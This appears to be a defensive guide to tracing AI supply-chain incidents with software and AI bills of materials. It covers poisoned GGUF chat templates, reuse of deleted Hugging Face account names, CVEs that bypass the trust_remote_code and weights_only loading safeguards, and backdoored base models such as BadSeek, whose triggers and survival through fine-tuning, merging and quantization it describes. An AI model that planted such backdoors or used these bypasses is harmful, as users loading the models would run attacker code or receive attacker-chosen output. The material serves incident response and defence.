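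### Re-quantized, converted and cleaned files

Quantizing a model means storing its weights with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Publishers often offer the same model at several levels of quantization. The stored numbers differ between these versions, so neither a whole-file hash nor a weights-only hash will match across them, even though users may think of them as one model in different sizes. An advisory that gives a hash for one version therefore does not cover the others.

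Conversion causes similar trouble. Many models are first released as Safetensors, another weight format, and someone later converts them to GGUF. The new file has a different header and arrangement, so its hash differs even where the weights are the same. Hashing each tensor separately might preserve some matches, but only if the conversion kept the same precision and layout.

gguf-radar can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data and leave the weights unchanged. The rebuilt file is safer but has a new whole-file hash, so a later search for the malicious file's hash would find no match, and the company could wrongly conclude that it never had the file. The team should record the original hash as the new file's ancestor, along with the cleaning date. Otherwise an investigator could overlook the weeks in which employees used the original.

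Re-quantizing can also change how dangerous a model is. The tool normally writes a new file from the tensors it has read, so it would drop any data after the last tensor. It would normally copy the chat template with the other metadata. A re-quantized Mir2k model would probably still print the command, but the file would contain nothing to unpack. A re-quantized timdedid model could be as dangerous as the original, because its attack is entirely in the template.

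For all these files, a lineage entry naming the exact source revision is more dependable than a hash search. Someone has to write that entry at the time of the conversion, however, and the conversion may have happened on a stranger's computer. (Fine-tuning changes the weights as well, and finding models derived that way is a harder problem.)

### Recording the template and tokenizer

The insurer's sample AI BOM has hashes for `model.safetensors` and `tokenizer.json`. In a Safetensors repository, the chat template is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, so a publisher could replace it without changing either hash. The commit hash would change, but if the insurer had copied the folder to an internal server and lost track of the revision, it would have no sign of the change. The template therefore needs its own entry and hash.

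For a GGUF file, a tool would have to extract the template first. An entry for an invented model might look like this:

```json
{ "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "example-lab/base-7b-gguf",
  "version": "a90c3f1",
  "components": [
    { "type": "file", "name": "base-7b-q4.gguf",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e61b0d7" }] },
    { "type": "data", "name": "chat template, extracted from the GGUF",
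      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "2c94fa8" }] }
  ] }
```

The template in the file may not be the one in use. llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option supplies a separate template when the server starts, and ThreatRoundup recommends using it with a template the team has reviewed. A company that follows this advice should also record the supplied template. Otherwise, a responder who looked only at the model file would report a server as exposed when it never used the malicious template, or as safe when someone had supplied a bad one.

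The tokenizer also needs its own hash, because someone who edits it can change the text that reaches the model or the user without touching the weights or the template. A GGUF file stores the tokenizer in its metadata, so an edit changes the whole-file hash but not the weights-only or template-only hashes.

Template hashes can be useful before any disclosure. Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, reported that Hugging Face had more than 180,000 quantized models in January 2026, about 88% of them in GGUF, and that only around 2,600 had distinct chat templates. If that figure is right, a security team could approve the common templates by hash and read only the unfamiliar ones. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* similarly searched 156,838 GGUF models for templates that departed from the usual patterns. In practice, almost no one inspects chat templates, according to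 the summary of a November 2026 conference talk published by OWASP (2026).

The team has to compute its hashes from the file it downloaded. Pillar Security found that an attacker can make a repository's page display a clean template while the download contains a different one, so a hash of the text on the page could give false reassurance.

### Old names with new owners

Mir2k and timdedid kept control of their account names, but a name on Hugging Face can also pass to a stranger. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a user or organization deleted its account, anyone could register the name again and upload a model to the old address. Software that requested the model by name alone would then fetch the stranger's version.

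If the account's owner deletes it, requests for the model fail until somebody takes over the name, and users may notice. A takeover is harder to spot after a transfer. When an owner moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so existing software keeps working. If the owner later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, a model the stranger uploads at the old address takes priority over the redirect. Users see no interruption and have no reason to check their code.

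The researchers tested this on the cloud services Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry, which both still offered models from deleted Hugging Face accounts. For each test, they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the environment where the service ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names were available to register. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for such models and blocking their deployment. The underlying risk remained when they published their findings that September.

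An inventory without revisions becomes ambiguous when someone else registers a deleted account's name. Suppose example-lab deletes its account in January and a stranger registers the name in March. The insurer's entry for `example-lab/base-7b` would look the same whether its copy came from the original owner or the stranger. An advisory about the stranger's model would match both, and a company that had downloaded the genuine model years earlier could treat it as malware.

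Cloud catalogs can also obscure a model's origin. A company that deployed a Hugging Face model through Vertex AI might never have connected to Hugging Face directly, so its proxy logs would not show a download from there. Its inventory might name Google as the supplier and omit the original repository. Responders could find the deployment only if the inventory listed both the supplier and the repository.

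### Pinning a revision

Pinning means telling the software to fetch one exact revision. With Hugging Face's library, a developer adds the commit hash to the request, as in `from_pretrained("example-lab/base-7b", revision="4b1d9e7")`. Later changes to the repository don't affect what it fetches. If a stranger takes over the account and uploads a different model in a new repository, the request should fail because that repository does not contain the commit.

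Pinning also makes the inventory easier to trust, because the service asks for the recorded revision at every restart.

But a pin keeps a model at one revision even if that revision is bad. A team that pinned a Mir2k model on November 25 would have kept the hidden program but avoided the trigger, while a team that pinned it two days later would have kept both. Each pin also covers only one repository, so an adapter or tokenizer from another repository needs its own pin. A pinned request stops working if the owner deletes the repository or the hub disables it, which is one reason Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a scanned copy in storage the organization controls.

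They also recommend searching code for model names in places developers might not expect, such as a function's default settings. A pin in the main program does not help if a test script requests the same model without one.

Pinning a revision relies on the hub to return the right files, while a hash recorded at download provides a separate check. An intruder breached Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, but a company that had recorded hashes before the breach could check for itself whether a file had changed since it was first downloaded. The hashes would still match if the file was malicious from the start.

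### Model signing

Signing a model adds information about who made it, which a hash in an inventory does not provide. The publisher computes a hash of the model's files and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed those exact files. NHIMG, a group concerned with machine identities, recommends requiring signatures for models that an organization will reuse or load automatically.

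Signing would help most with name reuse. A stranger who registers example-lab's old name does not have example-lab's private key, so the new model would fail the signature check. This works only if the insurer already has example-lab's public key and its software refuses models that are unsigned or signed with a different key, since the stranger can sign with a new key.

Signing would have done little against Mir2k, which could have put valid signatures on its clean templates on November 22 and on its malicious ones four days later. The signature also has to cover the template and tokenizer, because a signed weights file can come with an altered template.

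Third parties often make GGUF models by converting or re-quantizing somebody else's release, which invalidates the original signature. The person who did the conversion can sign the result, but the user then has to trust that person, whose account may be new.

An attacker can also steal a publisher's signing key. Responders would then need to find every model signed with that key after the theft, whatever account or filename the model appeared under. They could use an inventory to do this only if it recorded each model's signing key and a reliable signing time.

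## The Diffusers vulnerabilities: a flaw in the software that loads models

Sometimes the flaw is in the software that loads models, and a responder has to find that software before looking at any model. Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and audio, and people download it about seven million times a month. On July 27, 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described three CVEs in Diffusers: CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513. Each lets a malicious repository run code on a machine that loads a model from it. All three affect versions before 0.38.0, which fixes them.

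Some models need custom Python code, which their publishers put in the repository. The `trust_remote_code` setting is supposed to protect users from such code. When it is off, which is the default, Diffusers should stop with an error if it finds custom code, so that the user can read the code before running it.

Diffusers loads a model in two stages. It downloads the files, then it reads the downloaded settings again and imports whatever code they call for. The check for custom code was only in the download stage, so an attacker needed a repository whose code went unnoticed there and still ran in the second stage. The three CVEs cover different ways to do this:

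- In CVE-2026-44827, the two stages had different rules for recognizing custom code. A file with a particular name passed the check and then ran.
- In CVE-2026-45804, the download stage fetched the settings file and the other files in separate requests. A publisher who changed the repository between the two, a gap of about 0.3 seconds, could add code after the check. This works only when the files are not already in the cache. An attacker couldn't target one person reliably but could catch some of the users of a popular model.
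- CVE-2026-44513 covers models loaded from a local folder, and models combined with a pipeline (the code that coordinates a model's parts) from a second repository. Diffusers either skipped the check or applied it to the wrong repository.

The first and third vulnerabilities score 8.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and the second scores 7.5. Version 0.38.0 moves the check to the point where Diffusers imports the code.

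Local folders matter because many companies copy models to an internal server for safety. According to GitHub's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026), custom code in such a copy could run even with the safeguard on.

### Finding the vulnerable version with an SBOM

The first step is to find installations of Diffusers older than 0.38.0. An ordinary SBOM is enough because it lists Diffusers like any other Python package, with a purl such as `pkg:pypi/diffusers@0.37.1`. Scanners can match the flaw automatically because a flaw in a library plainly qualifies for a CVE, whereas people disagree about whether malicious models should get them.

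They could have done this long before July. Hugging Face released the fix on April 30, and GitHub published its advisory for CVE-2026-44513 on May 7. A team that compares its SBOMs with new advisories every day could have found its first match then, eleven weeks before Zaban and Shani's article.

The result depends partly on the vulnerability database. PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-41* (2026), an entry in the Python Packaging Authority's database, gives the purl for CVE-2026-44827 and lists every affected release up to 0.37.1. But on June 13 GitLab's *CVE-2026-44827* (2026) showed the same advisory as withdrawn, with no affected versions. OSV's *Diffusers* (2026), a record for CVE-2026-45804 in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, has no purl. Its list of affected versions stops at 0.16.0, although the version range in the same record runs up to the fix. A tool that used only the list would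 treat 0.37.1 as safe. Since one upgrade fixes all three CVEs, a single correct match is enough, and a second database is worth checking if a search of the first returns nothing.

An AI BOM adds nothing to this search. It also adds nothing in Security Magazine's PyTorch example (Nigro, *AIBOMs*, 2026), because an SBOM covering the same deployments would produce the same list. A single file can also hold both inventories. For example, the insurer's sample record lists its serving library next to its models, and only the library entry would matter here.

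### Choosing which of 40 services to patch first

Suppose an online retailer has 40 services that use AI models, some of which generate product pictures. Its security team wants to know which services to patch first. The numbers here are invented.

| What the team looks for | Field it uses | Where the field is | Services left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any service that uses AI models | Service name | Service register | 40 |
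| Diffusers is installed | Package purl | SBOM | 22 |
| The version is below 0.38.0 | Package version | SBOM | 17 |
| The service is running | Deployment link | Server register | 14 |
| It loads a model or pipeline from outside | Model purl, pedigree, `custom_pipeline` | AI BOM, with one added property | 10 |
| Nobody has reviewed the exact revision | Model revision | AI BOM and the team's review list | 6 |
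| It fetches the newest revision when it starts | Load setting | Added property or source code | 2 |

The team uses the SBOM to narrow the list from 40 services to 17, all of which need the upgrade. Three are not running, but someone could restart them from old container images, so the team has to rebuild those images too.

The model records help rank the other 14 services by showing that ten of them could run an outsider's code. Nine of the ten load models whose purl or pedigree leads to a Hugging Face repository. Some of these nine load the models from the retailer's own server, and a purl that pointed only there would not have shown where they came from. The tenth uses a model that the retailer trained itself, but it loads its pipeline from an outsider's repository through the `custom_pipeline` setting. The remaining four also use models that the retailer trained.

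Eight of the ten are pinned to a revision, but only four of those revisions have been checked for unexpected Python files. Pinning to a commit hash closes the gap between requests in CVE-2026-45804, because both requests then fetch the same commit.

The last two services fetch the newest revision from outside whenever they start, so a publisher could change what they run without any action by the retailer. Containers often start with an empty cache, and then every restart triggers a new download. The team should patch these two services first. One is the service with the outside pipeline, which would have been in the lowest-priority group if the team had looked only at where its model came from.

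CycloneDX has no dedicated field for `custom_pipeline`, but its general-purpose list of properties can hold the setting:

```json
"properties": [
  { "name": "retailer:custom_pipeline",
    "value": "example-artist/product-shots" },
  { "name": "retailer:pipeline_revision",
    "value": "not pinned" }
]
```

Other organizations' tools would not be able to interpret these names, and the entry becomes wrong as soon as a developer changes the code but not the entry. For a team with access to the source code, searching it for `custom_pipeline` and `from_pretrained`, the function that loads a model, may be more reliable.

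If the upgrade is simple, the team can rebuild all 17 images in an afternoon and skip the last four steps. Deciding which services to upgrade first is more useful when upgrades are slow or break other software. For services that have to wait, GitHub advises loading only models and pipelines from trusted, audited sources and searching local copies for unexpected Python files. The team could start with the four services whose pinned revisions nobody has checked.

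### The Transformers flaw of June 2026

On June 4, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's much more widely used library for language and other models. The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, also bypassed `trust_remote_code`. An attacker could add a field to a model's `config.json` that made Transformers download code from a second repository and run it. The model would then load normally, with no warning.

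The sources differ on which versions are affected. OSV's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) covers all versions before 5.3.0. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 up to the fix. Pluto Security also reports that the attack works only if the optional `kernels` package is installed. The company traced the vulnerable code to a change in 4.56.0, so its range is probably the better guide to what to patch first, though upgrading everything below 5.3.0 is still sensible.

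Checking for `kernels` could shorten the list considerably, and an SBOM is enough for this because `kernels` is an ordinary package. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions while the flaw was live, compared with about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. Downloads are a poor measure of installations, but a ratio below one in a hundred suggests that most installations of the vulnerable versions were not open to this attack. Pluto Security argues that the need for `kernels` concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, because `kernels` is common on the GPU servers that hold cloud credentials and company data.

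An SBOM would have produced no alert for almost three months after the fix. Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, ten days after Pluto Security's first report, but the CVE did not appear until May 24. In the meantime, the only public notice was a short item in the release notes that mentioned a security vulnerability but gave no severity. In late May, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads.

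Model records also help set priorities here, since a service that loads only the company's own models is at much lower risk. But an attacker would keep the harmful code in the second repository, which the model's inventory entry would not normally name. Pluto Security recommends searching downloaded `config.json` files for the field `_attn_implementation_internal`, which should not be in a file from the hub.

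### CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has its own safety setting, `weights_only=True`, which is supposed to let it read a checkpoint's weights without running any code hidden in the file. Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious checkpoint could run code anyway. GitHub published the flaw, which affects PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, as CVE-2025-32434 in April 2025 (*PyTorch*, 2025).

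The developers of vLLM, a program for serving language models, had relied on that setting to fix an earlier vulnerability. Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass* explains that the fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. A responder who checked only the vLLM version could have marked a vulnerable server as safe. An SBOM that lists both packages helps responders avoid this mistake, even where PyTorch was installed only because vLLM needed it.

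The format of the model file, which an AI BOM can record, matters much more for this flaw than for the other two. Software that reads weights from a Safetensors file does not use `torch.load`, so a service that loads only Safetensors files is usually less urgent to fix. The insurer's record shows that the base model's weights are in `model.safetensors`, but it gives no filename for the adapter, so the team would have to check the adapter separately.

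Safetensors gives no protection against the Diffusers and Transformers flaws, because the danger there comes from the files around the weights.

| | Diffusers | Transformers | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804, CVE-2026-44513 | CVE-2026-4372 | CVE-2025-32434 |
| Fixed in | 0.38.0 | 5.3.0 | 2.6.0 |
| Safeguard that failed | `trust_remote_code` off | `trust_remote_code` off | `weights_only` on |
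| What the attacker controls | Python files in the model's repository or another one | A settings file that points to a second repository | The checkpoint |
| Other package to look for | None | `kernels` | None |
| Most useful model fields | Source and revision | Source and revision | Source and file format |

The model's source matters in every column. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who could not upgrade asked how to repair the old version. The reply was that the CVE matters only for people who load untrusted models. This advice is reasonable if a team knows where all its models come from, and it can use model records as one way to track that.

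Teams that upgraded to PyTorch 2.6.0 have had to upgrade again, to version 2.10.0, because Zhou found another flaw in the same safeguard. GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) lists the flaw under the package name `pytorch`, but the PyPI package is called `torch`. An SBOM entry for `pkg:pypi/torch@2.9.1` would therefore not match that advisory, though it would match PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), which uses the name `torch`.

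### Copies that the SBOM misses

In the retailer's example, the first search excluded 18 services because their SBOMs did not list Diffusers. Some of those services may still use it.

A supplier's container image can include Diffusers even if the retailer's developers never requested it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45804* lists as affected two training images for OpenShift AI, its platform for building and running models. The images' names include PyTorch but not Diffusers. If the retailer generates its SBOMs from the lists of packages its developers requested, the SBOMs will omit these copies. Scanning the finished image should find them, and the supplier may also publish a VEX statement for the image.

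A developer may instead have copied part of the Diffusers source code into a project. The copy has no package name or version for a scanner to read. The team can search for distinctive filenames such as `pipeline_loading_utils.py`, which contains part of the code behind CVE-2026-44827, but this search would miss a renamed file.

Notebooks are harder to track because a researcher can install Diffusers in one, try an unfamiliar model and close the session without any build process producing an SBOM. If the notebook file survives, the team can search it for the library's name and see which model it loaded. The file often doesn't show the library's version, because an install command without a version number installs the newest release available at the time.

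If a service sends requests to another company's image generator, the vulnerable library would be on the provider's machines. Nigro recommends recording a hosted model's provider, region and client software version. With these details, the retailer would know whom to ask, but not which version of Diffusers the provider runs.

### Settings that neither inventory records

Some services let users enter the name of any Hugging Face model. No inventory can list the repositories these services will load in advance, so the team should patch these services early, even if every model in its AI BOM is trustworthy.

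Zaban and Shani also found a problem in Transformers that affects services with `trust_remote_code` turned on. The library sometimes fetches newer code than the revision it started with, so a publisher could add malicious code briefly and then remove it. They give no CVE number or fixed version, so an SBOM scanner has nothing to match. The team would have to search its source code for the setting. It could also search its logs for the warning that Transformers prints when it downloads a new version of a code file.

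Even an accurate SBOM can list a newer version of Diffusers than the one a service is running. A Python program keeps using the version it loaded at startup, so installing 0.38.0 does not take effect until the program restarts.

The upgrade also doesn't show whether a service ran malicious code earlier. The team can use old AI BOMs to find which repositories each service used, then search the cached copies for unexpected Python files. For CVE-2026-45804, the team can't rely on the hub's current files, because an attacker would have reversed the change within moments. The cache would probably hold two revisions downloaded at almost the same time, one with only the settings file and the other with the added code. An ordinary update between the two downloads could leave the same pattern, so the team would have to read the code. If the service ran in a container with temporary storage, that evidence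 was lost when the container stopped.

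## A backdoored base model: finding its fine-tunes, adapters and merges

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then it produces output that an attacker chose. The harmful behavior is in the weights, so there is no malicious script to find, and upgrading the loading software doesn't remove it. Anyone who builds a new model from those weights may carry the backdoor into a file with a different name and hash.

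BadSeek, from February 2025, is a public example of a backdoored model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (Shankar, 2025) describes making it by altering the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a code-writing model from Alibaba. BadSeek adds a script from Shankar's domain to web pages it writes, and when asked to screen emails, it treats any email from that domain as safe.

BadSeek was a demonstration, so a vendor that presents it as an incident is exaggerating. Shankar published the code and the triggers, and the model's Hugging Face page is titled *Backdoored Model*. *Model Behavior*, a Hackster article, reports that Shankar built it to draw attention to the threat. The security writer Bruce Schneier called it "scary research" in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025).

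Even so, people reused it. Its page has listed three quantized copies and 1,040 downloads in a single month. If an attacker released a similar model under an ordinary name, hundreds of people might build on it before anyone noticed. The advisory might name only the original repository, and each company would have to work out which of its models came from it.

### Lineage as a graph

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording lineage as a directed acyclic graph. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from each parent to every model made from it. "Acyclic" means no model can be its own ancestor. A fine-tune, which is a model somebody has trained further, has one parent. A merge combines the weights of several models, so it has two or more parents.

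In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to build graphs linking models to their parents. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members across five generations, and some families reached nearly 40 generations. A responder who checks only each model's immediate parent would miss most of a family like that.

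The following family is invented. Its base model contains a backdoor, and a software company runs five services on the models below it.

```
example-lab/coder-7b        base model with the backdoor
├── web-coder               fine-tune
│   ├── house-style         adapter for web-coder
│   └── full-stack          merge of web-coder and sql-coder
│       └── full-stack-q4   quantized copy
└── sql-coder               fine-tune
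    └── full-stack          the same merge, reached a second way
```

The company's security team starts with `coder-7b` and searches for every model that lists it as a parent, which turns up `web-coder` and `sql-coder`. The team then searches for models that list either of those as a parent, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. Finally, it looks up where each model is running. The table shows the result with every link recorded and with one link missing.

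| Service | Model it runs | Every link recorded | No link from `coder-7b` to `web-coder` | No link from `full-stack` to `full-stack-q4` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website builder | `web-coder` | Found | Missed | Found |
| Code reviewer | `web-coder` with `house-style` | Found | Missed | Found |
| Report generator | `sql-coder` | Found | Found | Found |
| Developer assistant | `full-stack` | Found | Found | Found |
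| Assistant on laptops | `full-stack-q4` | Found | Found | Missed |

Without the link to `web-coder`, the team misses the website builder and the code reviewer, even though the company's own records of both services are correct. The team still finds the merge through `sql-coder`. If the person who made the merge had listed only `web-coder` as a parent, the same missing link would have hidden four of the five services.

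The record linking a model to the backdoored base may be on another publisher's page. A child's metadata normally names its parent, because the publisher of a base model can't know who will reuse it. If the company downloaded `full-stack-q4` from a third party, its AI BOM might list `full-stack` as the parent but no earlier ancestors. The team would then depend on the hub for the rest of the ancestry, and a takedown could remove a page in the middle of the chain. Copying the whole ancestry into the AI BOM at download, with a revision for each model, is safer.

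### Matching both the adapter and its base

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights, *W*, unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*. For an input *x*, the adapted layer computes *Wx + BAx*. The adapter file contains only *A* and *B*, so neither its contents nor its hash can show which base model a server loads it with.

One server can load many adapters onto the same base, and someone can later move an adapter to a different base. The AI BOM therefore needs separate entries for the base and the adapter, and each deployment record needs to show which pair is running. In the example, a search for `web-coder` finds the code reviewer because of its base. If the advisory had named `house-style` instead, the team would need to find the adapter, and the website builder would not be affected.

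Sometimes an adapter causes harm only when combined with a particular version of the base model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained adapters that gave correct answers on the original base model but wrong answers on certain inputs once the base was quantized. This happened in content moderation, financial sentiment analysis and choosing which software function to call. The attacker changes neither the base nor the quantization method. A company that had tested the adapter only with the full-precision base would have approved it, so the adapter's inventory record should also include how the server quantizes the base.

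### How many models name a parent

A publisher can name a model's parent in a `base_model` tag on Hugging Face, but Horwitz and colleagues found a named parent for fewer than 30% of the hub's more than 1.5 million models. That share may have changed since, because the hub is growing quickly. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on August 8, 2025, in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*.

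Some models without a parent tag were trained from scratch and have no parent, so a share below 30% does not mean that all the rest are missing a link. The existing tags give the parent's account and model name but not its revision. Hugging Face does not verify the tags, so an uploader can name the wrong parent by mistake or on purpose.

Model card text can fill some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) took 2,055 derived models whose base was known, ignored their tags and extracted the model names mentioned in their cards. These names included the correct base for 54.3% of the models, and when they did, it was almost always the first one mentioned. The result would probably be worse for models whose base nobody has documented. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of all models have no card, and that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its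 parent's.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that both model publishers and users ranked undocumented base models among the most serious barriers to tracing lineage.

### Inferring ancestry from weights

Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tune's weights still resemble its parent's. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that compares samples of a model's weights with those of known base models. For a model with seven billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of downloading all 15 GB.

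The tool's main test used models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent for all 13 scored models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The tool also missed a model whose maker had added layers, because it does not compare models of different depths.

Weight comparison is particularly useful for quantized copies, which exact hashes can't connect to the original. A 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. modelDNA can also estimate the proportion of each parent in a merge. For Monarch-7B, whose publisher had released the recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. However, the user has to supply a list of possible parents, and the estimates are misleading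 if a real parent is missing from it.

Bin Adil and Aamir describe a match as statistical consistency rather than proof. An attacker can rearrange a model's weights to hide the resemblance. The tool cannot detect distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs, because the two models share no weights.

### Inferring ancestry from outputs

If the company has no model file because a supplier hosts the model, it can compare outputs instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a test that relies on fine-tunes often answering much as their parents do. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), Li, Zeng and colleagues ran this test on 160 true pairs of base and derived models and 2,400 unrelated pairs. They report 99.32% precision and 91.25% recall, which works out to 14 missed pairs and one false alarm. A newer output test, *Stemma* (2026), assumes that nobody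 has adapted the suspect model to evade it, which may not hold for a deliberate backdoor.

Both kinds of comparison can show that two models are related without showing which came first. The order matters because a backdoor in a fine-tune does not affect its parent or siblings. To infer the order, *Witness Overlap* adds a third model from the same family. Suppose two fine-tunes have moved the same distance from their parent in unrelated directions. Measured from the parent, the directions to the two fine-tunes are at a right angle, with a cosine of 0. Measured from either fine-tune, the directions to the other two models are only 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.71. The model with the lowest cosine is therefore probably the parent.

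In a test on 176 models from 16 families, this method identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-and-child comparisons. It was less reliable at distinguishing parent-and-child pairs from sibling pairs, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The test checked its results against the relationships listed in Hugging Face's metadata, some of which may be wrong.

BadSeek would be a hard case for all of these methods. It is almost identical to the clean Qwen model outside its first layer, so their fine-tunes would look very similar. modelDNA would probably report a tie between the two models. An output test would probably match a BadSeek fine-tune to both, and it would also flag many harmless Qwen fine-tunes as relatives of BadSeek. Comparing only the first layer might separate the two groups if later training had not changed that layer much. For a backdoor this small, a correct `base_model` tag is more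 useful than any of these tests.

### Whether the backdoor survives

A model descended from a backdoored base may no longer have a working backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the model behind BadSeek, using a different backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored model on harmless programming tasks, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests merging a backdoored Llama-3-8B model with clean ones. Both papers compare an ordinary backdoor with one designed to survive, and the table shows how often each still worked.

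| Change to the model | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor designed to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Zhan and colleagues) | 20% | 74% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (Zhan and colleagues) | 20% | 76% |
| Merging, across four methods (Yuan and colleagues) | 0% | 92–100% |

The ordinary backdoors had worked every time before these changes. Fine-tuning therefore helps considerably, but a company can't rely on it, especially if the attacker expected people to build on the model. In another experiment, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The fine-tuned model was almost exactly as accurate at that task as one made from a clean base, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

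The evidence on whether quantization disables a backdoor is mixed. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), simple 4-bit rounding stopped the backdoor's output in every model tested. But only three of the models had reliably produced that output beforehand, and the experiment did not use standard quantization methods. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found that quantization is not a reliable defense for models that process images. One backdoor still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits but failed at 8 bits, so lower precision does not necessarily make a model safer.

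A descendant can also be more dangerous than its parent. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes models that seemed harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously when converted to GGUF. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that never worked in the published model, even with the trigger present, but worked more than 91% of the time after merging. *All-in-One* (2026) extended this approach to 13 ways of quantizing, pruning or merging a model. A clean test of the parent therefore doesn't justify dropping its descendants from the search.

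### Testing the models that match

A lineage match gives the company a list of models to test but does not confirm that any of them has a working backdoor. The team should test each model as deployed, with the same adapter and quantization. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, after finding that the effect varied between quantization methods and between models.

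If the trigger is public, as it is for BadSeek, the team can ask each model to write a web page and check whether the script appears. One attempt is not enough, because an ordinary backdoor worked only 7% of the time after fine-tuning in the largest model that Zhan and colleagues tested. At that rate, there is about a 23% chance that 20 attempts with the trigger would all miss the backdoor, and about a 3% chance that 50 would.

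A clean test result means much less if nobody knows the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research meant to lay the groundwork for a practical scanner for open-weight models. A company could also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) added a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore it. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the later training removed almost all of the rest. But a company that did not know the original trigger could not check whether the method had worked.

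Replacing the model with a clean one is often simpler, but code that the old model wrote may remain in the company's products. For BadSeek, the team could search its source code for Shankar's domain. Finding the script there would be much stronger evidence of harm than a lineage match, and the team would have to remove it even if it had already deleted the model.

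## The withdrawal of LAION-5B: finding models trained on a withdrawn dataset

LAION-5B is a dataset of more than 5.85 billion web links to images, each paired with a text description. LAION, a German nonprofit, assembled it from a public index of the web, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, after a researcher found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

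LAION's automated collection had picked up the links from the web, and its filters had missed them. No attacker had poisoned the dataset, but a company that wants to know which of its models were trained on LAION-5B has the same tracing problem as if one had.

### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, David Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory matched images in LAION-5B against databases of known child sexual abuse material and used classifiers to find new candidates. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organizations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION also took down an older dataset, LAION-400M. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford advised anyone who had built training sets from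 LAION-5B to delete them or get help cleaning them.

Nobody could safely publish the bad links, because that would have directed people to the material. For the next eight months, most companies could search only for the dataset's name. Child-protection organizations make hashes of known material available to AI developers but not to the public, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*.

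Responders also can't open a suspect image to check it, and the rules on keeping it differ between countries. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said that such data must be deleted immediately, but Kale and colleagues note that developers in the United States have legal duties to report and retain it. A company with copies in both countries needs legal advice before it deletes anything.

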